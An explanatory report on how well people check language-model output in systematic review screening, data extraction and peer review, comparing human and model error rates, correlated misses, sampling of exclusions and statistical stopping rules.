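# Human checking of AI-assisted systematic reviews and AI-assisted peer review

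## What do systematic reviews and peer review check, and how often do people get it wrong?

In a systematic review, researchers find, select, assess and combine all the research on one question, using a method fixed in advance. Doctors and the panels that write clinical guidelines rely on these reviews because a single trial is often too small to settle a question. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers in the field to judge a manuscript before accepting it for publication.

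Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now sort search results and copy numbers out of papers for systematic reviews. They also comment on manuscripts submitted to conferences, or write whole reviews of them. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output, and how much that helps depends partly on how often people get these tasks wrong without AI.

### The stages of a systematic review

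A team reviewing whether exercise classes prevent falls in older people, for example, first writes down the question and the rules for which studies are eligible. It then searches bibliographic databases with a query broad enough to miss very little, so most of the records it retrieves are irrelevant. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, examined 25 reviews from one American research centre and found that, on average, only about 5% of the retrieved records reached the final list.

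Screening, the work of deciding which records are eligible, happens in two passes. In title and abstract screening, a screener reads only the title and abstract of each record and excludes those that plainly don't fit. In full-text screening, the screener reads the remaining papers in full and makes the final decision. A record wrongly kept in the first pass adds only a few minutes of reading in the second. Wrongly excluding one is much more serious, because nobody looks at the record again and it is usually lost.

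The next step is data extraction, in which someone copies the results and study details from each included paper into a structured table. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a fall, the main data are the numbers of people who did and did not fall in the exercise group and in the comparison group. These four counts form a two-by-two table. The team also assesses each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that weaknesses in its design or conduct distorted the result. For example, half the exercise group may have dropped out, or the staff who recorded falls may have known who had taken the classes. If the studies are similar enough, the team then pools their results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. A common weight is one divided by the square of the study's standard error.

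Review teams traditionally have two people make each judgement independently and settle disagreements by discussion or through a third person. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, say this custom keeps the eligibility rules consistent and catches random slips. They add that the handbooks recommending it mostly cite one study from 2002. According to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Cochrane, whose handbook many medical reviewers follow, accepts a single screener for titles and abstracts when two are not feasible, but treats two as essential for the final decision on a study.

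Automation is attractive because systematic reviews take so many hours. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 0.9 minutes per reviewer for each abstract, 7 minutes for each full text and 53 minutes for each data extraction, all of it done twice. Researchers have tried language models at nearly every stage. Scherbakov, Hubig and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of Large Language Models (LLM) as a tool*, searched for work on the subject in June 2024 and found 172 studies. Sixty concerned searching the literature, 54 data extraction, 43 title and abstract screening, 14 full-text screening, and 12 the assessment of quality and bias. Only 26 were actual reviews made with a model's help. Most of the others discussed how one might do this, so the early literature covers prototypes more than actual use.

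### Who does what in peer review

A journal editor reads submitted manuscripts, rejects some immediately and sends the rest to a few reviewers with relevant expertise. The reviewers write reports, the authors revise or reply, and the editor decides whether to publish.

Computer science publishes much of its best work at conferences, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reviewed papers. The conference received 24,661 submissions and accepted 26.6%. Its 17,886 reviewers read the papers and recommended decisions. Some had little choice about serving, because the conference requires qualified authors to review in return for submitting. The 1,728 area chairs, roughly one for every 14 submissions, recruited reviewers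 for each paper, monitored the quality of their reviews, ran the discussion and wrote a recommendation. In the main track, 251 senior area chairs supervised the area chairs and considered borderline papers. Four programme chairs ran the process and made the final decisions with the senior area chairs' support.

Long before language models, many venues used algorithms to match reviewers to papers (Liu and Shah, 2023, *ReviewerGPT?*). Models now affect the content of reviews too. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lists the main steps the large AI conferences have taken. In 2024, NeurIPS tried an assistant that checked papers against a submission checklist. In 2025, ICLR gave reviewers automated comments on their draft reviews. AAAI's 2026 conference supplied complete AI-written reviews alongside the human ones, and ICLR 2026 used models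 to screen papers before review. Journal publishers have been experimenting as well. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review* describes a tool at the Institute of Physics Publishing that compares reviews with one another and was piloted on about 500,000 of them.

### Terms for measuring a check

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a continually updated review, a crowd of online screeners kept 109 of the 123 eligible studies, a recall of 89%. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that a screener rejects. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* tested an AI platform that rejected 24 of the 41 abstracts human reviewers had excluded, a specificity of 59%.

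Both measures need a reference standard, the set of decisions that count as correct. The AI platform's test used the human reviewers' decisions as the standard. Those reviewers had disagreed 22 times over 160 abstracts, and each time an additional researcher's decision was counted as correct. Six of the platform's 29 screening "errors" were on these disputed abstracts, so it is unclear whether the platform or the people got those six wrong.

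A human in the loop is a person who must review, correct or approve a model's output before it is used. When Scherbakov and colleagues used a model for their own review, one person verified its full-text decisions and extracted data. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. For example, a screener might see "exclude" beside an abstract and agree before reading to the end. Kim and colleagues cite research from other fields in which AI assistance led people to rely on it too heavily.

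### How many studies human screeners miss

In a randomised trial, one screener missed 13% of relevant studies and two screeners together missed 3%, figures that are often cited. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues reported the trial in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020). They recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for classifying research records. After a training exercise, each participant received 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. The researchers scored 24,942 decisions against two published systematic reviews. Before rounding, the miss rates were 13.4% for one screener and 2.5% for two.

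Adding a second screener takes extra hours and also sends more irrelevant papers on to full-text reading. Specificity fell from 79.2% with one screener to 68.7% with two, as one would expect if a single vote is enough to keep a record.

The recall figures also provide a rough test of whether two people miss the same studies. If each person independently misses 13.4% of the relevant studies, a pair should miss 13.4% of 13.4%, or 1.8%. Pairs in the trial missed 2.5%. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is in the direction we would expect if some abstracts are hard for everybody. Correlated errors, meaning mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same items, make a second check less useful than it seems. The correlation appears to have been mild in this trial.

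A 13% miss rate is probably too harsh a baseline for professional screeners. Waffenschmidt and colleagues gathered four earlier evaluations, covering 23 single screenings by nine people, and left out students and anyone without screening experience. The median screening missed 5% of eligible studies. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience, one of whom missed 11 of the 19 eligible studies in one review. For seven of the screenings, researchers had rerun the meta-analyses without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in three, all screened by that same reviewer, and negligibly or not at all in the other four, all screened by experienced people. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* identifies three studies in which human recall ranged from 47% to 90%, though many of the screeners were students.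 A claim that a model matches human screeners therefore means little without knowing who those screeners were.

Another much-quoted figure, the 10.76% error rate of Wang and colleagues, measures something different. Two people screened each of 139,467 records, and any one reviewer's decision on an abstract counted as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included studies. About one decision in nine was wrong by this measure, but that does not mean reviewers missed one study in nine. Every study on the final list had at least one vote to include it, or it would not have reached full-text reading, so at most half the votes on those studies were wrong. Those studies made up 5.48% of the records, so wrong exclusions account for at most about 2.7% of all decisions. The other eight percentage points or so are wrong inclusions, which add reading time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that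 some of these may not be the screeners' fault, because the abstract left out information they needed.

The error rate also leaves out studies that both reviewers wrongly exclude, because these drop out of the process and nobody can count them. A model could match the 10.76% rate while wrongly including far fewer studies and wrongly excluding far more, which would leave a review team worse off. Wang and colleagues therefore seem too quick to suggest that a tool with a humanlike error rate may be good enough to serve as one of the two screeners.

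### Why a second extractor does not fix the data

Error rates look higher for data extraction than for screening, though definitions of an error vary too much for a reliable comparison. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant* cites an error rate of about 30% for a single extractor, counting any small discrepancy from the reference standard as an error. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites a check that found errors in 20 of 34 Cochrane reviews, and error rates as high as 77% for outcomes, the numbers used in the meta-analysis. Experience may help less in extraction than in screening. Both papers cite research in which it made no difference, although pilot data behind *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant* suggested that it did.

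Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, tested double data extraction, the traditional remedy for errors, in a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students. Each student extracted data from ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments, in random order, and a double-checking step followed. Double-checking lowered the error rate, counted by study, from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug trials and from 59.90% to 39.54% for the others, a reduction of about a third. These results support the blunter title of the 2024 preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*. The modest improvement is more worrying than the absolute error rates, which may not carry over to an experienced team because, as the researchers acknowledge, students are not professional reviewers.

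How the second person works seems to matter. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes an earlier comparison of two methods on 30 randomised trials. In one, two people extracted the data independently, and in the other, one person extracted the data and another verified it. Independent extraction had a total error rate 21.7 percentage points lower and took 49 minutes longer on average. A person who starts from a completed table apparently catches fewer errors than one who fills in a blank table. Anyone who checks a model's extraction is in the verifier's position, so this small study is relevant to AI-assisted reviews. However, across six meta-analyses, the pooled results barely differed between the two methods.

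### Peer reviewers disagree, and they miss planted flaws

The best-known test of consistency in peer review took place at NeurIPS, in 2014 and again in 2021. The organisers sent a subset of submissions, 170 of 1,678 in the first experiment, to two independent committees. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) summarises the two experiments as showing that a second committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers the first accepted. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, that share would be zero if the committees agreed perfectly and three-quarters if they chose at random. The NeurIPS result falls between the two, closer to random choice.

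Journals have done no better in some older tests. *Publishing Without Journals* describes one in which researchers resubmitted papers to journals that had recently published them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. The journals rejected eight of the nine papers that went on to review, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

Disagreement alone does not prove that reviewers miss errors, since two competent people can weigh the same paper differently. For that, someone has to plant an error and see who finds it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University whose team ran the test, gave more detail in a talk that Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reported for a student newspaper.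 The team had planted errors of varying subtlety in three papers. For the paper with the blatant one, 54 reviewers made no comment on the section that contained it, 19 judged that section sound, and one thought it looked fishy. (These add up to 74, which leaves five of the 79 unexplained.)

The 54 reviewers who said nothing about the error may not have reached that part of the paper, and Shah attributed much of the problem to time pressure. The 19 who called the wrong passage sound are harder to excuse. An area chair also cannot easily tell who has checked properly. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), the correlation between reviewers' stated confidence and how well they substantiated their claims was about 0.05, or practically zero.

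One planted flaw at one conference is weak evidence of how often reviewers miss errors in general. Boudreau, an economist at Northeastern University, surveyed the wider evidence and concludes that it does not show peer review to be highly ineffective. In his view, peer review works, but under tight constraints. Reviewers could be decent at rejecting weak papers even though the NeurIPS experiments show they are poor at ranking good ones.

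A human check is much easier to score in a systematic review than in peer review. The number of people in the comparison group who fell is printed in the paper, so anyone can see whether an extractor copied it correctly. Eligibility is less clear-cut. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suspect that screeners miss some studies because vague review questions force them to interpret the rules. Assessing risk of bias leaves even more room for interpretation. But a team can write its rules down, apply them twice and trace most disagreements back to a sentence in a paper.

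A peer reviewer also has to judge whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether the evidence is strong enough, and none of these questions has a known correct answer. Having people evaluate the reviews does not help much. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) had people evaluate reviews from NeurIPS 2022, and the evaluators disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. Baumann and colleagues treat disagreement among experts as worth protecting, since the point of asking several people is that they notice different things. Researchers can create known correct answers by planting errors, as Litvak (2026) did in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. This shows how many planted errors a reviewer catches, but nobody yet knows how closely they resemble the ones in real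 papers.

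## Where can people stand in AI-assisted screening, and which mistakes does each position catch?

Suppose the search for a review of exercise classes and falls returns 5,000 records, of which 100 are eligible. A language model screens the titles and abstracts with 95% recall and 90% specificity. It keeps 95 of the eligible records and excludes the other 5. Of the 4,900 ineligible records, it excludes 4,410 and keeps 490. The team now has 585 records that the model kept and 4,415 that it excluded.

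Full-text reading will expose the 490 wrong inclusions, but the 5 wrong exclusions will be missed unless a person looks at them again. The arrangements below differ mainly in how many of the 4,415 exclusions a person reads and how likely that person is to recognise an eligible study the model rejected.

### A person reads only what the model keeps

In the simplest arrangement, the person reads 585 records instead of 5,000, or 88% fewer. The 5 lost studies are not among the 585, so the person cannot recover them.

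A person who checks the model's selections removes irrelevant papers but can also lose more eligible ones. A screener with the 87% recall seen in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues would keep about 83 of the 95 eligible records the model kept, lowering overall recall from the model's 95% to 83%.

A real case comes close to these numbers. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 315 labelled abstracts from their own review of generative AI in computing education. They ran it on 8,277 other records, 34 of which human coders had marked for inclusion. The model kept 31 of the 34 and rejected 86% of the rest. Anyone checking only the records it kept would have read about 1,150, or 14% of the total, and would never have seen the other three studies. Running the model again would not have recovered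 them, because three runs with different amounts of randomness gave identical answers.

### A person and a model both read everything

Here the person screens all 5,000 records without seeing the model's decisions. This takes as much human reading as using a single human screener, and half as much as using the traditional pair. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* puts the time saved by dropping the second human screener at about 60%.

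The model dropped 5 eligible studies. A person with 87% recall should miss 13% of those, or 0.65 studies on average (5 × 0.13), so their combined recall rises above 99%.

This figure holds only if one vote is enough to keep a record. Many teams instead have a third person settle disagreements, who can also be wrong. In the example, the model and the first person would disagree about roughly 17 eligible studies, most of which only the model had kept. If the third person also misses 13% of these, the review loses another 2.2 studies, for a total of nearly 3.

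Keeping every record that gets at least one vote to include is safer but adds a lot of full-text reading. Single screeners in the same trial had a specificity of 79%, so they would send about 1,400 ineligible papers to full-text reading, compared with the model's 490. At the seven minutes per paper that Wang and colleagues cite, reading the extra 900 or so would take longer than screening all 5,000 abstracts.

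Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested two ways of combining two screeners on 23 Cochrane reviews. In "parallel" pairs, one vote was enough to keep a record, and in "series" pairs, both screeners had to vote to keep it. They tried every pairing of models, prompts and three human screeners on 800 abstracts, and 66 pairings kept every eligible study. That is less impressive than it sounds, because any parallel pair would do so if it included GPT-3.5 with a prompt that leaned heavily towards inclusion. GPT-3.5 with that prompt kept every eligible study on its own, but rejected only 39% of the ineligible ones.

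The estimate of 0.65 lost studies also assumes that the person's errors and the model's are uncorrelated. If the person misses 26% of the 5 studies that the model dropped, twice the usual rate, the expected loss is 1.3 studies. If the person misses 50% of them, it is 2.5. In the worst case, the person misses all 5. Testing each screener separately would not reveal this overlap, because a person who misses 13 of 100 studies has 87% recall whether or not those 13 include the model's 5.

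### Which screeners miss the same studies?

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared how people and models screened the same records. A scoping review maps the research on a broad topic, in this case how people read meaning into each other's gaze. After the review lead removed plainly irrelevant titles, 1,131 records remained. The lead screened all of them, and four master's students also screened them, dividing the records among themselves. The researchers also ran the full set through OpenAI's and Google's models seven times in March 2026.

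A record went on to full-text reading if the lead, the students, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 kept it. The lead then read the 859 papers that the team could obtain and judged 316 of them eligible.

The lead's recall was 82.9%, the students' 82.3% and GPT-5.4's 82.6%, and each sent between 42% and 45% of the records on to full-text reading. Gemini 3.1 had slightly higher recall, 83.9%, but kept 57% of the records. Recall seemed to depend heavily on how the researchers submitted the records. GPT-5.4's recall was 83% when it received about 100 records at a time and 67% when it received all 1,131 in one file. Gemini 3's recall fell from 77% to 66% in the same comparison. The design cannot establish that file size caused the drop, but a team that tests a model on small batches cannot assume the result holds for one large upload.

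The lead, the students and GPT-5.4 had similar recall, but the choice between them mattered much more when they were paired. The lead missed 54 of the 316 eligible studies and GPT-5.4 missed 55. If their errors were independent, they would have missed about 9.4 of the same studies (54 × 55 / 316). The table compares such estimates with the actual overlap, using the runs in which the models received about 100 records at a time.

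| Pair | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Records kept by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and students | 9.6 | 6 | 647 |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 | 9.4 | 9 | 648 |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 9.7 | 20 | 648 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 21 | 820 |
| GPT-5.4 and a repeat run | 9.4 | 40 | 548 |

The repeat run was a poor second screener. It missed 40 of the 55 studies that the first run had missed, although the two runs disagreed about 29 other eligible studies. The students missed the same studies as GPT-5.4 about twice as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent, while the lead did so hardly more often than chance.

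These results give a rough idea of how correlated errors might affect the 5 lost studies in the example. The lead missed 16% of the studies that GPT-5.4 had missed, the students 36% and the repeat run 73%. At those rates, the expected joint loss would be 0.8, 1.8 and 3.6 studies respectively.

The lead's results are probably too favourable, since the same person screened the abstracts and later decided alone which papers were eligible. The count of joint misses is probably also too low. A study could count as eligible only if at least one of the four chosen screeners had kept it, so the six joint misses of the lead and the students leave out any eligible study that both models also dropped. Nobody read the full text of the 209 records that all four excluded. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of these, and when the researchers looked again, they could not confidently rule out two.

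### Models vote and a person settles their disagreements

When two models screen every record, a person need only read the records on which they disagree. If both models had the recall and specificity of the example and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 890 records, which would spare the person 82% of the reading. On average, only 0.25 eligible studies would be wrongly excluded by both models. But the person never sees a record that both exclude, so the number of eligible studies missed this way depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

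Two AI models often missed the same eligible papers in a small check reported in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026), a scoping review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching. The models, Qwen and DeepSeek, come from different companies, and each judged which full texts were eligible. The reference standard was one reviewer's decisions on 60 papers, 53 of which were a clear include or exclude. Of the 38 eligible papers, Qwen missed 4, and DeepSeek missed the same 4 and one more. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of papers missed by both would have been about 0.5.

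Eicher and da Silva restored 4 eligible studies that both models had rejected, because those studies happened to be in the checked sample. Outside that sample, papers that both models rejected stayed excluded. The sample began as a convenience pilot, so we can't use it to estimate how many other eligible papers both models rejected. Still, the 4 errors suggest that choosing models from different companies is weak protection against shared mistakes.

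Adding a third model makes a wrong agreement less likely. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) proposes accepting a decision only when three models are unanimous and giving the rest to a person. Before that, at least two people screen 10% to 20% of the records to test the models, and the team returns to manual screening if the models do badly. Across six datasets, the models were unanimous on about four records in five, but on only 57% in one dataset. In the 5,000-record example, people would read 500 to 1,000 records for the test and about a fifth of the remainder. That makes 1,400 to 1,800 records in all, 64% to 72% fewer than if they screened every record.

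Hilkenmeier and colleagues found that unanimous decisions were more accurate than majority votes. But the comparison favors unanimity, because unanimous decisions were scored only on the records where the models agreed, which are presumably easier, while majority votes were scored on every record. Even on this subset, the three models unanimously excluded 15% of the eligible studies in one dataset and 12% in another.

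The initial test also gives little protection when eligible studies are rare. A tenth of the 5,000 records would contain about 10 eligible ones. If the models kept all 10, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

### A model checks the decisions of two people

A model can also serve as a third reviewer after two people have screened everything, to catch studies that both people missed. This saves no reading. In the example, people would still make 10,000 screening decisions, and they would have to recheck any record where the model's decision differed from theirs. If the two people together miss 2.5% of eligible studies, as in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, they lose 2.5 of the 100. A model with 95% recall would flag nearly all of those if its errors were independent of theirs.

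Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, tried this with GPT-5 on sets of 35, 70 and 146 full-text papers for three questions in orthopaedic surgery. Two people and the model judged each paper separately, and a senior researcher settled any disagreement.

GPT-5 kept all 9 eligible papers on the first question and 14 of 15 on each of the second and third. It kept only one of the 212 ineligible papers. Each set took 18 to 58 minutes and cost $0.84 to $3.29.

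The two people disagreed about seven papers, and the model's answer matched the senior researcher's decision every time. On seven other papers, the two people agreed and the model disagreed with them. These are the cases that justify having a third reviewer. The model was right about four of them, finding one eligible study that both people had rejected and three ineligible ones that both had kept. It was wrong about the other three, but the extra checking seems worthwhile when each false alarm means rereading a single paper.

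The accuracy figures deserve less weight. With only 15 eligible papers, a recall of 14 out of 15 is compatible with a true value anywhere between 68% and almost 100%. The senior researcher looked only at the 14 of 251 papers on which someone had disagreed. For the other 237, Vivekanantha and colleagues assumed that the unanimous decision was correct, so any mistake that all three shared counts as a success for the model.

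GPT-5 had also chosen the papers for the test by screening titles and abstracts, which cut 2,747 records to 35 on the first question. Any eligible study it dropped at that stage was missing from the test. The results therefore support using GPT-5 to check human decisions on full texts, but they give little evidence of how many eligible studies the whole process lost.

### Uncertain records go to a person

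Some teams let the model decide the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person. How much reading this saves depends on the confidence threshold for referral. The person won't see a wrong exclusion if the model gave it a high confidence score.

Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2026, *AISysRev*) built a screening tool that shows each model's decision with a rating from 1 to 7 and a probability between 0 and 1. They tried it on 137 papers about time pressure in software engineering. Two experts on the topic considered 6 papers easy to include and 107 easy to exclude. The models tended to go wrong on the other 24, which were borderline. For instance, one abstract about hackathons mentioned time pressure only in passing among its findings. The experts thought it worth keeping for full-text reading, but the models often excluded it.

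If the same share of the 5,000 records were borderline, a person would read about 880, saving 82% of the reading. But referral depends on the models' scores identifying the borderline papers. The experts chose these 24 by their own judgement, and the trial did not test whether the scores would have picked out the same ones.

The gaze review gives some reason for doubt. Figalová and colleagues told the models to label a record "unclear" whenever the abstract did not settle whether the study was eligible, and they counted every unclear record as kept. GPT-5.4 still excluded 55 of the 316 eligible studies instead of labelling them "unclear".

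The share of all mistakes that a referral rule catches can also overstate its value. In the example, the model makes 495 mistakes, of which 490 are wrong inclusions. A rule that referred only those 490 to a person would catch 99% of the mistakes but recover none of the five studies the model wrongly excluded. Anyone judging such a rule should therefore check what share of the wrong exclusions it catches.

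### A person checks a random sample of the exclusions

A team can also read the 585 inclusions and then check a random sample of the 4,415 exclusions. The sample may recover a lost study or two, but its main use is to estimate the largest number that could remain. Even if the sample contains no eligible studies, more could remain among the exclusions than most people would expect.

Suppose the person checks a random sample of 300 of the 4,415 exclusions and finds no eligible studies. If the exclusions included one eligible study, the chance that the sample missed it would be 4,115/4,415, or 93%. If they included two, the chance that the sample missed both would be (4,115/4,415) × (4,114/4,414), and each further study adds another factor of the same form. These probabilities come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws from a finite pile without replacement.

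If the model missed 42 eligible studies, the chance of a clean sample is 5.1%. If it missed 43, the chance is 4.8%. At 95% confidence, the team can therefore rule out 43 or more missed studies, but not 42. If the model kept 95 eligible studies and missed 42, its recall was 95/137, or 69%. A common shortcut gives nearly the same limit. After a clean sample of n records, up to about 3/n of the pile could be eligible, which here is 1%, or 44 records.

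To show that recall is at least 95%, the team must rule out six or more missed studies. If the exclusions contain six missed studies, the chance that the sample includes none of them is roughly the unsampled share raised to the sixth power. That chance is 5% when the unsampled share is 0.607, so the person has to read the other 39.3% of the exclusions, or 1,735 records, and find no missed studies.

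| Clean sample of exclusions | Missed studies it cannot rule out | Lowest compatible recall | Total read, with the 585 inclusions | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 42 | 69% | 885 | 82% |
| 600 | 20 | 83% | 1,185 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 90% | 1,585 | 68% |
| 1,735 | 5 | 95% | 2,320 | 54% |

Checking the largest of these samples, 1,735 records, would take about 30 hours at roughly a minute per record, the lead's pace in the gaze review. If the model has missed 5 studies, that sample will contain two of them on average and has only an 8% chance of containing none. With a smaller sample, the team might be falsely reassured. Even if the model had missed 20 studies, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about a quarter of the time.

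These calculations assume that the person recognises every eligible record in the sample. If the person has 87% recall and finds no eligible records in a sample of 300, there could be up to about 48 missed studies instead of 42.

### A person reads down a ranked list until a stopping rule is met

In the last arrangement, software sorts the records by how likely they are to be eligible and a person reads from the top. *Combining Large Language Model Classifications and Active Learning for Improved Technology-Assisted Review*, by Bron, Greijn and colleagues, describes the usual procedure, in which the person labels a batch of records, the software learns from the labels and re-sorts the rest, and the cycle repeats. Older systems use simple statistical classifiers, while Bron and colleagues add a language model's judgements on each eligibility rule. They cite evidence that good systems find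 nearly all the relevant records within the first 5% to 40% of the list.

The person cannot tell when that point has come, because nobody knows how many eligible records are left. A popular rule of thumb is to stop after a run of irrelevant records. Huotala and colleagues mention ten in a row as a possible cutoff for rapid reviews, where speed matters more than completeness. But a person who follows such a rule may stop too early and miss a whole cluster of relevant records. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, saw many lists in which relevant records stopped appearing for a while and then returned, perhaps because the software had found a new cluster of them.

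Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, offer a stopping rule with a statistical guarantee, based on the same reasoning as the sample of exclusions. The team chooses a target recall and a confidence level, say 95% for both. The person reads down the ranked list for a while, then switches to reading unread records drawn at random. After each draw, the software calculates how likely it would be to find so few relevant records if recall were still below the target. When that probability falls below 5%, the person can stop.

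Suppose the person has found 95 eligible records and 4,415 records are still unread. Recall is below 95% if six or more of the unread records are eligible, since 95/101 is 94.1%. The software therefore calculates the chance of finding no eligible records in the random draws if exactly six remained. Six is the cautious assumption because finding none would be even less likely if more remained. As before, the person can stop after 1,735 draws with no eligible records.

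If the person finds an eligible record during the random draws, the total found rises to 96, and recall is below target if the pile held at least seven when those draws began. Finding only one of seven becomes improbable enough only after about 2,300 draws. In general, the number to test (seven here) is the total found so far divided by the target recall, minus the number found before random drawing began, plus one, rounded down.

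If the ranking is poor, the person has to read more before stopping, but this guarantee still holds. With a rule of thumb, a poor ranking can lead to missed studies. Checking the result after every draw makes it more likely that screening will stop early by chance, a problem that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not solve formally. In their simulations, however, the rule stopped too early in almost exactly 5% of cases, as intended.

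Safer stopping rules save much less reading. On 21 datasets from completed reviews, the rule missed the 95% target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. A variant that treats the latest stretch of the ranked list as if it were a random sample missed the target in 1% of runs and saved 17%, but it assumes the ranking is at least as good as chance. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of runs.

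The rule requires the most checking when eligible studies are rare. In one dataset, 47 of 5,999 records were relevant. When the software had helped find 45 of them, recall was above 95% and 5,029 records were still unread. To prove that recall was this high, a person would have had to rule out the possibility that three relevant records remained among those 5,029. That would have required drawing nearly 3,200 of them at random without finding a relevant one.

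Repke and colleagues later compared 15 stopping methods on 81 datasets, and the rule by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen was the only one that never stopped before reaching its target. (Müller-Hansen is an author of both papers.) With a 95% target, people using this rule read an average of 34% of the records that remained after recall had reached 95%. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records achieved an average recall of only 34% across the settings they tried. Even a perfect stopping rule would have saved less reading than the older estimates suggest, because in half of the simulated lists a person had to read about 49% of the records or more to reach 99% recall.

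A stopping rule also treats the person's labels as correct. If a reader with 87% recall stops at a calculated recall of 95%, the true figure is closer to 83%, because the reader wrongly excluded some eligible records higher up the list. A second screener is still needed to catch those errors, since the rule only limits how many eligible records are left unread.

*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that a team doing a full systematic review should stop screening early only if it can say how confident it is of having reached a given recall. Few published reviews let a reader check this. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 reviews from Cochrane and two similar organisations in which software had excluded records that no person read. The reviewers did not state their stopping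 rule in 57 of these reviews, and they discussed the possible bias or limitations in only seven.

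## How is a screening model tested before it is trusted?

In November 2025, four organisations that publish systematic reviews agreed on common rules for AI. They were Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under their *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), review authors are responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They may use AI, under human oversight, if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They must also report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, and give evidence that it suits their review.

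The rules are based on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors. Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* dates the first version to September 2024 and the second, made up of three papers, to summer 2025. The second version had been updated twice by April 2026.

The third RAISE paper sorts uses of AI into five categories, from acceptable with a brief disclosure to not acceptable. The current advice for every tool built on a language model is to "proceed with mitigations". Flemyng says in *Right tool, right job* that, in practice, a team must either have people verify the outputs or validate the tool within its own review. Thomas and Hair put screening among the uses that need validation. Nested Knowledge, a company that sells such tools, interprets this in its guide *Responsible use of AI in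 evidence Synthesis* to mean that outputs may go unchecked only if the validation finds them adequate, for example comparable to human work.

Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, writes that there is no agreement on how well a tool must perform to be "adequate", or how certain a team must be of its performance. She also writes that a team meets the requirement for human oversight by meeting the other requirements. Oversight in this sense is a documented decision about how to use the tool, and it doesn't require anyone to read a particular excluded record. If nobody reads the excluded records, the review depends on how well the tool was validated.

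### Four ways to test a model

The easiest test is to repeat the screening from a finished review. Researchers give a model the records and eligibility rules that the reviewers had, then compare its decisions with the reviewers' decisions. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025) assembled a large collection of such tests for software engineering in *SESR-Eval*. They went through the data packages of 169 reviews and found usable screening decisions in only 24, which gave them 34,528 records. Nine models then screened every record from its title and abstract, with no worked examples in the prompt.

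The seven larger models performed about equally well, but the results differed greatly between reviews. Averaged over all nine models, recall was 86% in one review and 28% in another. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, a good result on one finished review is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the next.

A replay also can't show whether reviewers would notice a model's wrong exclusion or agree with it. Researchers can combine the model's decisions with the votes that reviewers cast at the time, as Sanghera and colleagues did, but those reviewers never saw the model's suggestions.

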